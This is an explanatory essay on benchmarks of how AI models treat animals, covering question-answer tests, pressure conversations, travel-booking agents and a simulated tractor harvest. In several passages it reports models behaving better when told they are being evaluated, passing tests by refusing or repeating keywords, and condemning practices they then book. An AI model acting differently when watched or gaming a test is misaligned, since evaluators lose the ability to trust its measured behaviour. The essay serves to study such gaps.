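In 2025, researchers presented AnimalHarmBench, which tests whether models' answers could lead to harm to animals. According to Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, a model could score well on that test by refusing to answer or repeating the right keywords. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* has another model grade the answers on 13 criteria, such as acknowledging evidence that an animal can suffer. GPT-4.1 scored 0.72 out of 1, Grok 4 Fast 0.70 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.65.

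Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, came last with 0.555. But after the research group Compassion in Machine Learning trained it on about 3,000 extra documents, it came first with 0.723. This gain was as large as the original gap between it and GPT-4.1.

Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter's *Stated values, revealed habits* compared six models on a later version of AnimalHarmBench and found a modest link with ability. Models that scored higher on ARC-AGI-2, a set of logic puzzles, tended to score higher on AnimalHarmBench too. The author suspects that both tests reward working out what the person who set them wants. With only six models, the link could also be due to chance.

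Answers to single questions may not show the largest differences between models. Anima International found that most models call animal welfare important when asked directly. They differ more in whether they notice the issue in requests that don't clearly raise it, and most in whether they defend animal welfare when it conflicts with other goals or the user objects.

Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, measured this with 1,088 scripted conversations. Each began with an ordinary request, such as one from a farm whose consultant recommends taking calves from their mothers at birth instead of after 24 hours. The user then asked for the model's view on the animals' welfare and argued against it three times, for example by saying that higher standards would ruin farmers. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The seven models scored between 0.37 and 0.58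 for noticing the welfare issue unprompted and between 0.31 and 0.76 for keeping to their view under pressure, a range about twice as wide.

Two highly capable models, Claude Opus 4.7 (0.76) and GPT-5.5 (0.66), were best at holding their views under pressure. This is some of the better evidence that ability and concern go together, but Grok 4.3 (0.35) did worse than the older Llama 3.3 70B (0.42). The seven models all came from different families, so differences in training could explain the ranking. Holding a view firmly is also different from caring about animals, since a model that resists pressure well might defend any view it had stated. Three experts who scored some of Claude's conversations agreed only weakly with one another, and their scores were on average 0.27 lower than the automatic grader's.

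### What models do when they can act

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by having them book trips for imaginary customers. The customers never mentioned animal welfare, and the researchers wrote each scenario so that a harmful option best matched the wording of the request. For example, a customer who wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville could get a bullfight or a flamenco show. Booking at random would have avoided harm 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided harm 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did significantly worse.

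Newer models did not always avoid harm more often. GPT-5.5 avoided harm in 19% of its bookings, while the older GPT-4.1 did so in about 37%. The *TAC Evaluation Report* describes an earlier run in which GPT-5.2 avoided harm more often than GPT-4.1 (45% compared with 37%), and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 did no better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (32% and 33%). The low scores partly reflect helpfulness, because the bullfight was the closest match to the request. This fits the prediction that models' concern follows the interests of developers and users. It is hard to call the models unusually callous without knowing what human travel agents would book.

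The researchers then told the models that they worked for a travel company that valued people, animals and places. Every model improved, but GPT-5.5 gained at least 69 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 gained only 17. The more capable model had shown less sign of these values on its own, but was much better at acting on them once told about them.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a later experiment, in which nine models drove tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it, which used no extra fuel, or go around it, which usually used two units out of about 200. In one version of the instructions, the models were told that their score depended partly on their morality, which was not defined. The other version did not mention morality.

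| Model | Animals driven over when morality counts | When instructions omit morality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | not comparable |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

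Every model avoided almost all the rocks, which damaged the tractor, so the models did not drive over animals because of driving errors. OpenAI's newer models drove over far fewer animals than GPT-4o mini when the instructions said that morality counted, but this advantage mostly disappeared when the instructions omitted morality. Anthropic's Sonnet 5, however, drove over more animals than Haiku 4.5, even though Sonnet 5 is newer and larger.

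The researchers also switched off two models' ability to reason before answering, leaving the underlying models and their training unchanged. With morality in the instructions, turning reasoning off raised the share of animals that Haiku 4.5 drove over from 4.5% to 94.3%, and GPT-5 mini's share from 5.4% to 60.9%. Without morality in the instructions, reasoning changed the figures by less than eight percentage points, and both models drove over at least 91% of the animals either way. Reasoning made a large difference only when the models had a moral aim as well as a harvest to bring in, which fits Hume's view that reason helps us pursue our aims but doesn't supply them.

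Even then, deleting four lines about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals, cut Sonnet 5's figure from about 18% to 3% and Gemini's from 39% to 4%. A ranking that changes this much with a few lines of text is weak evidence of lasting differences between models.

### Why a trend is hard to interpret

Developers train their models towards particular values, so if Claude Opus shows a lot of concern for animals, the reason could be its ability, Anthropic's training or both. Training could have this effect without mentioning animals, because a model that learns to be considerate towards people may extend this to other beings.

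Training can change how a model reasons about animals even when its general abilities stay the same. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that training a model on 3,000 artificial documents brought its score on a test of reasoning about animals to 77%, compared with 40% for training on example instructions and answers, without reducing its general abilities. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 further training examples on unrelated subjects. A developer could therefore unintentionally weaken a model's concern for animals while training it to follow instructions better.

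Models also pick up attitudes from what people write. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the wording of passages about animal welfare, one feature at a time, and trained a small Llama model on each version. Nine of the ten features changed the positions the model took. In the travel bookings, models avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but a camel ride in Morocco only 2% of the time. They tended to avoid the activities for which a larger share of public discussion concerned animal welfare (rank correlation of 0.58 across 13 scenarios). A more capable model may simply have learned more thoroughly which practices people criticise.

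Finally, models may not act on the views they express about animals. According to the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter, models that condemned elephant trekking in answers to AnimalHarmBench booked elephant treks when they acted as travel agents. More capable models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested. In the tractor game, Sonnet 5 drove over 19% of the animals by default, 10% when told it was being evaluated, and 0.6% when told that its treatment of animals counted towards its score. If more capable models work out these things without being told, their scores will rise even if they treat animals no better outside tests.

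### A comparison that would isolate capability

The evaluations mostly compare finished products, which differ in size, training text and values training all at once. To isolate capability, researchers could build models at several scales from the same text and with the same methods. They would give half the models at each scale identical training in concern for animals, and give the other half none. Let *C* be a model's capability, *V* be 1 if it received the values training and 0 if it did not, and *A* its score for treating animals well. A simple model of the results is

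*A* = *a* + *bC* + *dV* + *eCV*.

Here *b* is how much each unit of capability adds without values training, *d* is the effect of that training at zero capability, and *e* is how much that effect grows with each unit of capability. If reasoning widens concern by itself, *b* should be positive. If capability only helps a model pursue the values it was given, *b* should be close to zero and *e* positive. The tractor results look more like the second case, although the moral aim there came from the instructions and the models had different training.

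The score would have to cover choices made during ordinary tasks as well as answers to direct questions, so that more capable models could not score higher just by recognizing the test. Researchers would also need to train several models of each kind, because small changes in training or wording can shift the results.

Even a positive *b* would have two possible explanations. A larger model might infer on its own that animals' interests count, or it might have memorized more of what Singer and others have written. Researchers could test this by removing arguments for animals from the training text and checking whether larger models still showed more concern. Either result would be consistent with the orthogonality thesis, but if larger models did still show more concern, that would be good evidence for Singer's view.
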